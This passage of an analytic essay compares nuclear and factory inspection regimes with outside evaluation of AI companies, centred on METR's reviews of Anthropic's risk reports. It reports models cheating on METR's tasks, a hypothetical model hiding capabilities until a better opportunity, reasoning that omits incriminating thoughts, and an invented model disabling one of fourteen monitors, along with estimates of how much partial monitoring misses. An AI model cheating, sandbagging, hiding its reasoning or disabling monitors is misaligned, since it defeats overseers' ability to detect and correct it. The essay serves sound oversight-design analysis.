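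A scheme that rewarded clean records would never have prompted this change and, if anything, would have made Iraq a candidate for lighter inspection in the 1980s. The discovery in Iraq also weakened the evidence about other countries, because the IAEA had used the same kind of inspection there, so it was reasonable to ask for wider access even from governments that nobody suspected. According to Baker, every weapons programme that the older system missed came to light or ended before it produced a weapon.

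Governments created wider inspection rights in response to a failure in one country, but the rights took six years to agree and remained voluntary. Iran began applying the protocol provisionally in January 2016 and stopped in February 2021, according to Hiroshima for Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS*.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports have relied mostly on evidence the company supplied. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a low risk of catastrophic sabotage, but METR could not check everything this conclusion depended on.

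METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that the company had not trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a dangerous ability, and that it knew of no reason the model's chain of thought would look misleadingly innocent. METR then arranged to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. By the time it published, it had interviewed only one, whose account did not differ substantially from Anthropic's. METR could not directly verify the company's estimates of how much the effective computing power behind its models had grown. It also had only Anthropic's word that no employee had reported a sabotage-related breach of the company's safety policy.

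At least one of Anthropic's answers needed correcting. The company first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. Such pressure matters because a model might learn to leave incriminating thoughts out of its written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR could discover the mistake because it could ask a further question and Anthropic was willing to look into it.

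METR said publicly that it had to assume good faith for many of Anthropic's claims, and that its practices would not be robust to a developer trying to game the review. In the formula, *d* may be fairly high for an honest company's mistakes and very low for deliberate deception. Several clean reviews could therefore be good evidence that a company is careful but weak evidence that it is honest.

The model itself could also be hiding its capabilities for now. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 would gain little by pretending to be less capable, because people would then use it less and give it fewer opportunities for sabotage. METR disagreed, because a model with harmful goals might accept limited access now to mislead researchers about the longer-term trend while it waited for more powerful models or a better opportunity.

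METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered Claude Opus 4.6, again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. But METR knew of minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, and inferred that there might be more. In its own tests of how long a task each model could complete, METR had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated and five in which Opus 4.5 did, though it had not checked the two models in the same way. Anthropic also told METR privately about flaws in one of its sabotage tests that had probably led it to overstate the model's skill. METR was therefore slightly less worried about that result, but thought undiscovered errors in the other experiments slightly more likely.

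Some of METR's recommendations would make a clean result more informative. Anthropic monitored about 10% of the use of Claude Code, its programming tool, and METR suggested raising this towards 100%. If the company picks 10% of sessions at random, it has only a 10% chance of checking a single session that goes wrong. In its 2025 review, METR had also suggested testing the monitors on models deliberately trained to misbehave. This would give an estimate of *d*, but the estimate would probably be too high because, as METR pointed out, the faults researchers had planted in earlier experiments were common and easy to trigger.

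A staff survey shows how a count of zero can mislead. Anthropic reported that none of 16 employees believed Opus 4.6 could, with some additional tooling, replace an entry-level researcher within three months. METR noted that five had originally answered otherwise, with three thinking it likely and two thinking it already possible. In March, it appeared that all five had changed their answers only after Anthropic contacted them again. When METR received more details for its next review, it learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question and that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no.

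Even a genuine zero out of 16 would have proved little. If the 16 were a random sample, that result would be compatible with up to 17% of all staff holding the opposite view, by the exact version of the rule of three. The lowest estimate that employees could choose was "less than 50%", so all 16 could have ticked it while believing there was a 40% chance. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion mainly because of outside evidence, including months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. That was also a clean record, but it came from many users whose tasks Anthropic had not chosen.

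These reviews gave Anthropic about a year to observe METR's discretion and competence. In October 2026 the company granted METR employee-like access, and its announcement, *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), mentioned the earlier reviews. But METR had learned much less about whether Anthropic was hiding anything, so Anthropic had better grounds for trusting METR than METR had for trusting Anthropic.

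Later that month METR published a review that still depended almost entirely on Anthropic's own account. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) used only the company's internal version of its August report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, though it made no redactions. Reviewers with this kind of access can judge whether an argument would hold if its facts were true, but they have little means of checking those facts.

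For another section of the same report, METR had much deeper access. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reported that METR received internal data over about 11 weeks and interviewed employees. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report (August 2026)* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's May review supported the company's conclusion about Opus 4.6 without raising such a warning. The two reviews covered different models, so the different finding does not prove that the earlier one missed anything. But the internal data let METR estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year before, which a survey of 16 employees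 could not have established.

Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from publishing its more detailed estimates of the acceleration. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that revealing what drove the acceleration would help competitors and show others how to go faster. METR had to take less on trust than in its earlier reviews, but the public could not see the evidence and still had to trust METR's account of it.

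## Whether early full access makes scrutiny complacent

One objection to full access at the outset is that it may make people complacent, which could mean four different things. The public may stop worrying because inspectors are present. Inspectors may start to defer to the people they work beside. Inspectors may also receive so much material that they overlook what matters. The host's own staff may check less carefully because they expect outsiders to catch mistakes.

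Only the claim about too much material directly concerns how much access inspectors have, and even there team size matters as much. Deference depends mainly on how long the same inspectors stay and who pays them. Public confidence depends on what people believe about an inspection, which may have little to do with what the inspectors can see. A host's reliance on outsiders could grow with either the breadth of their access or the length of their stay. Narrow early access would therefore remedy some kinds of complacency at most.

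### The fear of a lulled public

American critics of arms control warned for decades that treaties would lull the public. *Lulling and Stifling* (Arms Control Wonk, 2014), by Stimson Center co-founder Michael Krepon, collects examples. Before the Senate approved the partial test ban of 1963, Lewis Strauss, a former chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, warned that popular peace pacts often turn out to be "a first step on the path to disaster". General Maxwell Taylor, the country's most senior military officer, feared that euphoria would make the West less vigilant.

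The Senate responded by demanding safeguards, which led to more than 700 underground nuclear tests. The United States evidently did not relax, but the critics may still have been right to worry, because their warnings may have prevented the complacency they predicted. When similar fears arose about the missile agreements of the early 1970s, Henry Kissinger argued that a country should not have to keep up tension with its rival to carry out defence programmes that it needed anyway to survive.

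*Superpower Arms Control* (Carnesale and Haass, 1987) compared such claims with the history of several negotiations, including talks on nuclear testing, long-range missiles and anti-satellite weapons. *Foreign Affairs* reported that the book's evidence contradicted the idea that agreements lulled the United States into spending less on defence. However, the book was commissioned by the US government's own arms control agency, which had an obvious interest in that finding.

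Statistical work covering a longer period gives a more mixed answer. *Military Buildups and Arms-Control Agreements* (Koubi, 1994) found, using data from 1816 to 1992, that agreements limiting the level of arms tended to come when military build-ups were already slowing, and that military spending stayed lower only in the short run. A thesis, *Arms control agreements*, puts the restraint at about three years. A brief fall in spending is hard to interpret, because governments sign such treaties partly to save money. But if treaties had made countries seriously complacent, spending would probably have stayed low for longer.

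This evidence is about treaties rather than inspectors, and defence spending is at best an indirect measure of how alert a country is. *Arms Control and German Fears* (1987), a Los Angeles Times review of Carnesale and Haass's book, suggests that the test ban may also have made testing more acceptable to the public by moving it underground and out of sight, while both countries continued to develop new weapons.

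The presence of evaluators could similarly make people less concerned about what an AI company is building. METR worried about this in its early years, when it had done some work with AI companies under confidentiality agreements and without enough access for a proper evaluation. It published a statement partly to dispel the idea that it officially oversaw all the leading companies and would warn people if anything alarming happened. Narrow access therefore does not prevent false assurance, and may even increase it, because the public knows that an evaluator is involved but not how little it can see.

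### Auditors who return to the same factory

Deference is easier to study among inspectors, because auditing companies record who visited which factory and what they reported. Clothing and electronics brands, for example, hire auditors to check whether suppliers obey rules on child labour, wages, working hours and safety. Some of these audits have failed badly. In 2012 auditors certified a factory in Pakistan a few weeks before a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped by locked emergency exits.

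Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, which one large auditing company carried out between 2004 and 2009. The average audit found 6.5 violations. Teams that included someone who had audited the factory before reported 4% fewer, or about 6.2.

Factories may also improve between audits. Second audits found almost one violation fewer than first audits, and fourth audits found almost three fewer. Short and colleagues therefore compared audits of the same factory and controlled for the number of earlier audits, so ordinary improvement should not explain the 4%. The auditing company also assigned auditors mainly by language and availability, so it is less likely to have sent returning auditors to improving factories.

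Familiarity had a smaller effect than who paid for the audit. Auditors reported 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid instead of the brand.

Experience had the opposite effect, though the gains diminished over time. By the paper's estimates, a team whose longest-serving member had two years at the auditing company would report about 6% more violations than a team whose longest-serving member had one. Training also helped, with seven extra courses leading to about one more reported violation per audit. Replacing a returning expert with a novice could therefore lose a company more than it gained. Rotation works best when experienced people replace each other, which may be difficult in AI evaluation because the field is young.

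All the audits came from one company, so the 4% difference was between individual auditors rather than firms. This is useful for AI because METR could send different employees to Anthropic each year, and Anthropic would still be dealing with an organisation whose security and competence it had had time to judge.

### Recalls after repeat inspections

An auditor who knows a factory well may report fewer violations because they have learned which small faults to ignore, so a lower count doesn't prove that they have become lenient. Ball, Siemsen and Shah (2017), in *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, examined American inspections of medical device plants and looked at how often the manufacturers later had to recall a product, a measure that inspectors don't produce themselves.

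The data covered 4,767 inspections and 2,863 recalls from 2,244 plants over seven years, according to DOTmed (2017). The recall rate was 21% higher after an investigator's second visit to a plant, and 57% higher after the third, than after the first. The results of an investigator's first inspection also predicted future recalls well, but the results of later visits did not. George Ball saw a risk that investigators were becoming complacent, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *Rotating FDA inspections at manufacturers to reduce medical device recall rate* (2017).

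The larger increase rests on few cases. The online appendix to *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* lists 1,285 second visits but only 171 third visits. The researchers also estimated that rotating investigators could prevent about 100 recalls a year, or 20% of the total, which looks optimistic. Repeat visits made up a third of all inspections, and if every inspection would otherwise have been followed by the same number of recalls, the published increases would account for only about 8% of recalls. The share could be larger if investigators returned most often to plants that already had many recalls, but then repeat visits might partly reflect trouble rather than cause it.

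Still, the two studies used different measures in different industries, and both suggest that new inspectors notice or report things that returning ones do not. Neither study followed inspectors who shared an office with the host for months. Embedded evaluators see the company's staff far more often than factory auditors see managers, so familiarity could affect them more.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

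An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives much stronger evidence about what causes lax inspection. Since 1996, many of the state's most polluting plants have had to submit a yearly audit. Normally, a plant chooses and pays a private auditor, who visits three times a year and reports to the state's pollution regulator.

A plant could buy an audit report for as little as $200 to $300, often less than the cost of taking and analysing the samples, even though the rules already looked strict. Auditors had to have technical degrees and renew their certification every two years, and they could lose it for an inaccurate report. No audit firm could work at the same plant for more than three years in a row.

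*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment that divided 473 plants at random into two groups. One group stayed in the ordinary system. In the other, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated the measurements, unannounced, after a random fifth of the auditors' visits. In the second year the researchers also linked pay to accuracy, so that the most accurate third of auditors earned 50% more than the least accurate third.

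In the ordinary system, 29% of audits falsely reported that a reading met the legal standard. The pattern was particularly clear for particles in smoke, where auditors put 73% of readings just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of the permitted amount, while independent measurements put only 19% there. Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80% less likely to report compliance falsely. The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, which is modest compared with the usual differences between readings, and the dirtiest plants made the largest reductions.

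Some auditors worked in both groups at the same time, and they reported more truthfully about plants that could not dismiss them. The improvement therefore did not come only from the new system attracting more honest auditors. The old system also rotated auditors, but this did not keep them honest while the plants chose and paid them.

The experiment changed several things at once, so Duflo and colleagues could not isolate the effect of random assignment, central payment or repeat measurements. Evidence from the second year suggests that the reward for accuracy helped. The repeat measurements were probably also a serious threat, because if an auditor falsified the results of ten visits, there was an 89% chance that the engineers would check at least one of them.

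The researchers also tested whether more inspections alone would help, as described in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013). Retired staff from the regulator roughly doubled government inspections at a random selection of plants, from two a year to four. The regulator then cited more of these plants for violations, but in the preliminary results their pollution did not fall significantly. Duflo and colleagues thought too many steps still separated an inspection from a penalty for the penalty to have much effect.

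The extra visits did not make the inspectors lax, at least at this frequency. But the visits achieved less than the combination of independent payment, random assignment and checks on the auditors' work. An AI company that gives evaluators more access but still selects and pays them may get a similarly disappointing result.

### Whether hosts leave the checking to outsiders

The Gujarat plants reduced their pollution when outside scrutiny improved, presumably because they expected the regulator to learn the truth. AI evaluators can't fine a company or close it, so their presence gives it a weaker reason to take care.

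The medical-device study partly supports the opposite effect. Enno Siemsen, who co-wrote it, suggested that growing familiarity between managers and a returning investigator may let a plant relax its standards, according to Cutting Tool Engineering's *UI study*. This would explain why recalls became more common whatever the inspection had found. But his explanation concerns managers who have learned what an investigator will tolerate. The worry about full access is slightly different, because it is that managers may sincerely believe outsiders will find whatever they themselves miss.

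In the earlier invented case, a model switches off one of its fourteen monitors and an engineer notes this in a log. If evaluators can read the log from the first day, the engineer may leave the matter to them, and they may assume the engineer has already looked into it. The incident could then go without a proper investigation, although everybody had access to the evidence.

Narrow access would remove the engineer's excuse, but it would also keep the evaluators from noticing problems. It would be better to require the company to investigate each serious incident and write down its conclusion before hearing the evaluators' views. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports already follow roughly this order, with Anthropic making its own assessment before METR criticises it. Someone at the company would need to be clearly responsible for smaller incidents that never reach a report.

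Those who commission inspections can also become complacent. Short and colleagues interviewed managers at brands that hired factory auditors, and found that they chose an auditing firm with great care but mostly let the firm decide whom to send. The auditing firms considered availability and language, and several of their managers preferred to send a returning auditor because the visit would be quicker and cheaper. Few worried that the same person might find less. A government or a company's board could make the same mistake if it required outside evaluation but never asked who did the work or how long the same people had been doing it.

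### Six people and a whole laboratory

In October 2026, Global Security Mag collected security specialists' reactions to the placement of six METR employees inside Anthropic. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," said Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, though he thought six were better than none.

Anthropic has compared embedded evaluators to bank examiners, but Krell thinks the comparison weakens the company's case. He pointed out that large banks have teams of resident examiners, rotating staff and decades of experience with examination. METR's employees have to read internal reviews, training records, incident reports and test results, and also design their own tests. Krell expects them to spend most of their time just keeping up, and he wants Anthropic to add evaluators as its models become more capable.

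A rough calculation shows how much a small team could miss. If a company produces 10,000 relevant records a month and six evaluators can read 1,500 of them, chosen at random, they have a 15% chance of reading any particular record. They have a 56% chance of reading at least one trace of an incident that leaves traces in five records, such as a log entry and a few messages. If they are so overloaded that they recognise the importance of only half the traces they read, their chance of noticing the incident falls to 32%.

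Narrow access does not solve this problem. If the company handed over only 1,500 records of its own choosing, the team could read them all carefully, but it would have no chance of finding the incident if all five traces were in the other 8,500. Less material helps only if someone knows in advance where the danger is likely to be, and a new evaluator usually doesn't. Keeping full access and increasing the team from six evaluators to twelve would raise the chance of reading at least one trace from 56% to 83%.

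Evaluators can also do better than reading at random. They can search for the names of monitoring programs, ask engineers what worried them that month, or follow one suspicious entry through several systems. These methods require broad access, even if the evaluators use only a small part of it. They could have an AI model search the records too, but they would need a reason to trust it more than the model they were investigating.

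METR has described staff shortages as a limit on its work. In its early years, it could not promise to evaluate every leading company's models thoroughly at short notice. But it thought the companies' reluctance to share access and information was a bigger obstacle, and that placing an observer inside a company would take less work than running a full evaluation. Now that METR has much broader access at Anthropic, the number of staff may matter more than it did then.

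### What rotation costs the host

None of these studies compared inspectors who started with broad access to those who started with narrow access. The evidence for either approach is therefore indirect, but it gives little support to the idea that narrow early access keeps inspectors alert.

The medical-device study even points the other way, since an investigator's first inspection of a plant was the most informative. If this is also true of AI evaluators, a company that restricts a new evaluator to a few questions limits that person's access just when they are most likely to notice something odd. Under gradual widening, evaluators see the most revealing records only after they have known the company's staff for a year or two. Rotating evaluators could correct this, as long as the company extends its trust to the evaluator's organisation, so that newcomers don't have to start again with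 the narrowest access.

Rotation also has to preserve what the team learned from a baseline inspection. If six evaluators each stayed for a year, with two leaving every four months, four people who knew the company would remain at each change. One of them could tell the newcomers that there should be fourteen monitors. The newcomers could first recheck a random fifth of their predecessors' conclusions, much as the engineers in Gujarat repeated the auditors' measurements. Apollo Research's planned four months at OpenAI would limit familiarity more strictly, but might leave too little time to learn how the company works.

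Rotation increases the host's risk of leaks because more people see its secrets. Over three years, the rotating team would involve 22 people instead of six. If each person had a 1% chance of leaking something important, however long they stayed, the chance of at least one leak would rise from about 6% to 20%. For a permanent team of twelve, it would be about 11%. A company could reasonably object to these risks even if it had no wish to hide anything from the evaluators.

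It would be harder for a company to object to independent payment on the same grounds, because changing who pays the evaluator would not reveal any more of the company's secrets. Even an evaluator on a fixed fee has a reason to please a company that can decide not to rehire it. Several AI companies could instead pay into a common fund that assigned and paid evaluators, as the researchers did in Gujarat. Each company would still need to check an evaluator's security and conflicts of interest.

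## What happened when arms control waited for trust

Governments have several times accepted a narrow form of inspection and left the rest for later. This section compares four cases in which much depended on the later stages: the nuclear programmes of Argentina and Brazil, the American purchase of uranium from Russian warheads, the freeze on North Korea's plutonium plants, and the long dispute over Iran. The South American scheme and the uranium purchase turned out well. North Korea built nuclear weapons, and at the end of November 2026 inspectors still could not see the most dangerous material in Iran.

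This difference depended more on what the governments had put off, and on whether the host could still get to the dangerous material while they waited, than on the length of the good record, which mattered little.

### Argentina and Brazil

In the 1980s Argentina and Brazil were both learning to enrich uranium, which can be used in reactor fuel or in a bomb, so each had reason to wonder what the other was making. Neither had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the IAEA had no right to inspect all their nuclear work. They had agreed to cooperate on peaceful nuclear work in 1980, when both were under military rule. In 1985, under civilian presidents, they jointly declared that their programmes were peaceful, according to NTI, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers.

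The declaration did not end the suspicion. In August 1986 the newspaper *Folha de São Paulo* reported holes in the ground at Serra do Cachimbo, in northern Brazil, supposedly for a nuclear test. According to the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, Argentina's president, Raúl Alfonsín, made an unprecedented offer to his Brazilian counterpart, José Sarney, inviting him to Pilcaniyeu, an enrichment plant that Argentina knew had worried Brazil. Sarney went in July 1987. The next year Alfonsín visited Aramar, where Brazil was developing centrifuges to enrich uranium.

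The presidents' visits were a shallow form of inspection. A visiting president doesn't count drums of uranium or take samples, and his hosts choose the route. But the visits began with the buildings that caused the most alarm, which a host widening access gradually would normally leave until last. Each country was both host and inspector, so it revealed about as much as it learned.

The two governments took two years to decide on the next stage, for which no document had set a condition. In 1990 Brazil's new president, Fernando Collor, went to the intended test site and threw a spadeful of lime on it to signal that the country was giving up nuclear explosives. That November the governments created a common system of accounting for nuclear material, began inspecting each other and opened talks with the IAEA, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Agreement on Cooperation for the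 Development and Application of the Peaceful Uses*. In July 1991 they set up a joint agency, ABACC, to run the system, which covers all the nuclear material in both countries. *1991 Agreement Between the Republic of Argentina, the Federative Republic of Brazil* (1991), published by the Centre for International Law, brought in the IAEA on 13 December.

According to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, in late March 1994 the four parties were still discussing the format of the first lists of nuclear material, and the IAEA expected to start checking the lists by the middle of the year. Almost seven years had passed since Sarney's visit, and for the first three no outsider had kept a full count of either country's material. If either country had moved uranium to a hidden store in 1988, no tour would have revealed it, and a list drawn up in 1994 could have left it out.

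There is no evidence that either country did this, and the arrangement has lasted. ABACC now regularly inspects 77 nuclear facilities in the two countries, according to Physics Today's *ABACC to the future*, and they are two of only six states without nuclear weapons that can enrich uranium.

Access has remained incomplete, however. Around 2004, 17 years after the first visit, Brazil and the IAEA disagreed over how much inspectors could see of the centrifuges at a new plant in Resende. Brazil had screened the centrifuges to protect their design, and the two sides settled on a partial view. Brazil and Argentina also did not join the Additional Protocol.

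### The purchase of Russian weapons uranium

After the Soviet Union broke up, the United States worried that thieves might steal uranium from retired Russian warheads, or that Russia might put it back into weapons. In February 1993, the United States agreed to buy 500 tonnes of the uranium over 20 years for about $12 billion. Russia would first dilute it from weapons grade, which is more than 90% uranium-235, to the 3% to 5% that power stations use. According to *HEU Transparency Program*, a paper on the American monitoring, the two governments designed the deal to avoid the "rigid verification procedures" of earlier treaties.

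Fuel deliveries began in June 1995, before any American monitor had visited a Russian plant. The Americans generally gained monitoring rights at each plant only once negotiators had signed a technical annex for it, according to *Status of Transparency Measures for U.S. Purchase of Russian Highly Enriched Uranium* (1999), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress. As a result, about a third of the fuel delivered by the end of 1998 came from plants that nobody was monitoring yet.

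The US government had deliberately accepted this gap because it wanted the uranium out of Russia quickly. Deliveries up to that point came from 51 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, or about 2,040 warheads by the Energy Department's estimate, so the unmonitored third would correspond to roughly 680.

The first monitors arrived in February 1996. They could watch Russian workers turn metal chips from weapons parts into gas, put American seals on containers and copy the plants' records. From August they had a permanent office at the Ural plant in Novouralsk and could enter the plant every day. At the other plants, they were limited to six five-day visits a year and had to give 30 working days' notice.

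The largest single increase in inspection rights came in October 1996, when Russia agreed to let the Americans use their own portable detectors and install instruments on the pipes where the blending took place. In return, Russia received a $100 million advance for uranium that it would deliver later. The advance cost the buyer only the interest on that money, which would have been about $5 million if Russia delivered the uranium a year later and the interest rate was 5%.

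Only eight months had passed since the first visit, so a long record of good conduct cannot explain the agreement. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2024), which helped to run the monitoring, describes it as a process for building confidence that Russia was converting weapons uranium. That confidence was mostly American, and it did not necessarily make the Russians more willing to open their plants. Logistics also explain part of the growth. *Implementation of U.S. transparency monitoring under the U.S./Russian HEU purchase agreement* reports that the number of monitored plants rose from two to four, partly because Russia had sent the uranium to additional plants.

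The new instruments gave the monitors better evidence of what was in the pipes at the Ural plant. Until October 1998, they could ask for samples from those pipes only four times a year. Russian technicians took 11 samples in all while Americans watched, and the results showed that weapons-grade uranium was going into the blend. By the exact version of the rule of three, even with 11 good samples, something else could still have been in the pipe up to 24% of the time. The monitors had other evidence, including the plant's records and their daily visits, but an instrument that measures the flow continuously leaves much less time unchecked.

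Russia was slow to let the Americans install the instruments. The Energy Department reported in February 1998 that Russia had carried out 95% of the measures linked to the payment, but the Americans did not install the instruments at the first plant until January 1999, two years late. Russian officials had required licences for the equipment and worried about how the United States would use the data. One called the installation a pilot test with no specific plans to extend it, while the Americans insisted that Russia had already granted the right to install instruments at the other plants. The instruments eventually went into all three blending plants.

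Russia kept some places closed to American monitors no matter how well their visits went. By March 1999 the monitors had made 50 trips, in addition to the permanent presence at the Ural plant. They still could not watch workers cut up weapons parts, because the shapes were secret, even though the Energy Department had offered to let Russia cover the parts. They also could not enter the plants that took warheads apart. Russian officials told GAO that such access would need a separate arms control agreement. The monitors could be fairly confident that bomb-grade uranium was becoming fuel, but they could not show with their instruments that it had come from a warhead.

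The deliveries finished in 2013. The gaps in the monitoring did limited harm because the uranium left Russia. If some unmonitored reactor fuel had come from a source other than weapons, the United States would have wasted money on it, but Russia would not have gained a new bomb.

### North Korea

Before the Agreed Framework of 21 October 1994, North Korea announced that it intended to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. According to GAO's *Implications of the U.S./North Korean Agreement on Nuclear Issues* (1996), the United States suspected North Korea of having produced material for nuclear bombs. Under the framework, North Korea would freeze and eventually dismantle its graphite reactors and the plant that extracted plutonium from their fuel. The United States would arrange for two modern reactors, less useful for making bombs, and supply 500,000 tons of heavy oil a year in the meantime.

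The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-North Korea Nuclear Accord of October 1994* calls this a "sequentially staged process". The agreement's text, in Atomic Archive's *Agreed Framework*, and a summary by NTI describe what inspectors could do at each stage. The IAEA could monitor the freeze. Its ordinary inspections of other declared facilities would resume once the parties signed a supply contract for the new reactors. North Korea did not have to comply fully with its IAEA agreement until a "significant portion" of the reactor project was complete, but it had to do so before it received the key nuclear components. It would then have to take all steps the IAEA considered necessary to check its first report on its nuclear material, including any plutonium it had already made.

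The trigger was a construction milestone rather than a judgement about trust. North Korea could see the reactors going up before it had to reveal its past nuclear activities, and the suppliers would withhold the most valuable parts until it did. But the milestone depended on a large international building project, run by a consortium called KEDO, so any delay in construction also delayed the search for plutonium. When the Congressional Research Service described the project's progress, negotiators had finished the supply contract and only five of the 14 protocols they needed.

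In the meantime, inspectors could confirm that the frozen plants were making no new plutonium, but they did not know how much North Korea already had. They also had little chance of finding nuclear work at sites it had not declared.

In October 2002 the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment, which could provide material for a bomb without the frozen plants. The framework collapsed within months. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December, announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and tested a nuclear device in 2006. KEDO never finished the reactors, so the full accounting never came due.

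Defenders of the framework reply that the freeze stopped plutonium production at the known plants for eight years. By common estimates, the one working reactor could have produced enough plutonium for about one bomb a year, and North Korea was building two larger ones. The freeze may have prevented the production of enough plutonium for eight bombs or more, while the undeclared plutonium that worried American officials was probably enough for one or two. If negotiators had insisted on an account of past production before agreeing to a freeze, they might have got neither.

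This is a strong defence of accepting the freeze, but a weaker one of tying the accounting to the reactors. The freeze gained time, but the used fuel also stayed in North Korea, so the government could still undo much of the benefit. After the inspectors had gone, it announced that it had extracted the plutonium.

### Iran from the 2015 deal to the war of 2025

The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers gave inspectors wide access early on, while restrictions and sanctions on Iran were to ease later. In January 2016, the IAEA confirmed that Iran had taken the first required steps, other countries lifted many of their sanctions, and Iran began provisionally applying the Additional Protocol.

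*Annex V* of the deal, published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), set the next stage, Transition Day, for eight years after the deal took effect, or earlier if the IAEA reached its broader conclusion that all nuclear material in Iran was in peaceful use. The EU would then end more sanctions, the US administration would ask Congress to repeal others, and Iran's government would ask its parliament to ratify the protocol. Some restrictions on the nuclear programme would also begin to relax, according to Iran Watch's *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline*.

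The words "whichever is earlier" had a large effect. If the IAEA needed *T* years to reach its conclusion, the stage would open after

min(*T*, 8) years

A finding of peaceful use could bring the stage forward but was not required. If Iran had cooperated well enough for the IAEA to reach that finding after five years, the stage would have opened three years early. If the finding had taken twelve years, the stage would still have opened after eight, four years before the IAEA was satisfied. Had the deal said "whichever is later", Iran would have had to wait for the IAEA however long it took, and it would probably not have signed.

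Neither condition worked as intended, because the deal broke down first. The United States withdrew in 2018 and restored its sanctions. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and a rule requiring it to report plans for new nuclear facilities early. Inspectors also lost access to the workshops that made centrifuges, and the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) reports that the agency no longer knew how many centrifuges Iran had. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) at a Glance*, Transition Day fell on 18 October 2023, more than two and a half years after Iran had stopped allowing the wider inspections.

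On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan and agreed to an immediate inspection. According to *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (Davenport, 2025), inspectors were due there the next day. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities that day, and the IAEA cancelled the visit. A year later the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was. The United States joined the attacks on 22 June, the IAEA withdrew its inspectors, and in July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

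### The steps agreed in Cairo

The IAEA then tried to return in stages. Its director, Rafael Grossi, and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed an agreement in Cairo on 9 September 2025. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) summarises the steps. Inspections of undamaged facilities would go ahead with advance notice. For the damaged ones, Iran would first send a report on their condition and the material in them "at the earliest possible time". The two sides could then discuss how inspectors would check the report.

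Iran and the IAEA immediately disagreed about what they had signed. Grossi told the IAEA's board that the document covered all facilities in Iran, according to the IAEA (2025). Iran maintained that the agreement itself "does not create access", as Dawn's *IAEA, Iran differ on 'access' under new agreement* (2025) reported. The text was not public, so outsiders could not check which account was right.

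The IAEA announced 11 inspections at undamaged sites in Tehran and Isfahan within two days. Iran allowed only one at first. By early November it had let inspectors into four facilities in Tehran and the nuclear power station at Bushehr. Davenport writes that Iran had taken no steps under the agreement, but the IAEA noted that Iran had begun to allow inspections of undamaged facilities. Iran had sent nothing about the damaged ones.

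Iran had put off the inspections that would have covered its most dangerous material. Before the attacks, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade. That could be enough for up to ten nuclear weapons if Iran enriched it further, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of highly enriched uranium within a month, but it could not learn where this stockpile was from inspections at Bushehr, however many of them Iran passed.

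On 20 November 2025 the IAEA's board passed a resolution, by 19 votes to three with 12 abstentions, calling for Iran's full and prompt cooperation. Iran ended the Cairo agreement the same day, and Araghchi blamed the resolution for disrupting cooperation. The day before the vote, the four Western governments behind the resolution had said they were asking only for what Iran already owed. Both accounts may be true. Iran's safeguards agreement already required it to admit inspectors, but once the two sides had negotiated their gradual return, each visit began to look like a concession that Iran could withdraw in protest.

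The next year went no better. In February 2026 satellite pictures showed regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored enriched uranium. Iran refused the IAEA's request to look inside. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February. In June a 14-point memorandum set out principles for ending the war, and the IAEA expected inspections to go ahead, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). But inspectors visited only Bushehr that month and again in September, when the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council. In November the agency was still asking for "incremental steps", according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*.

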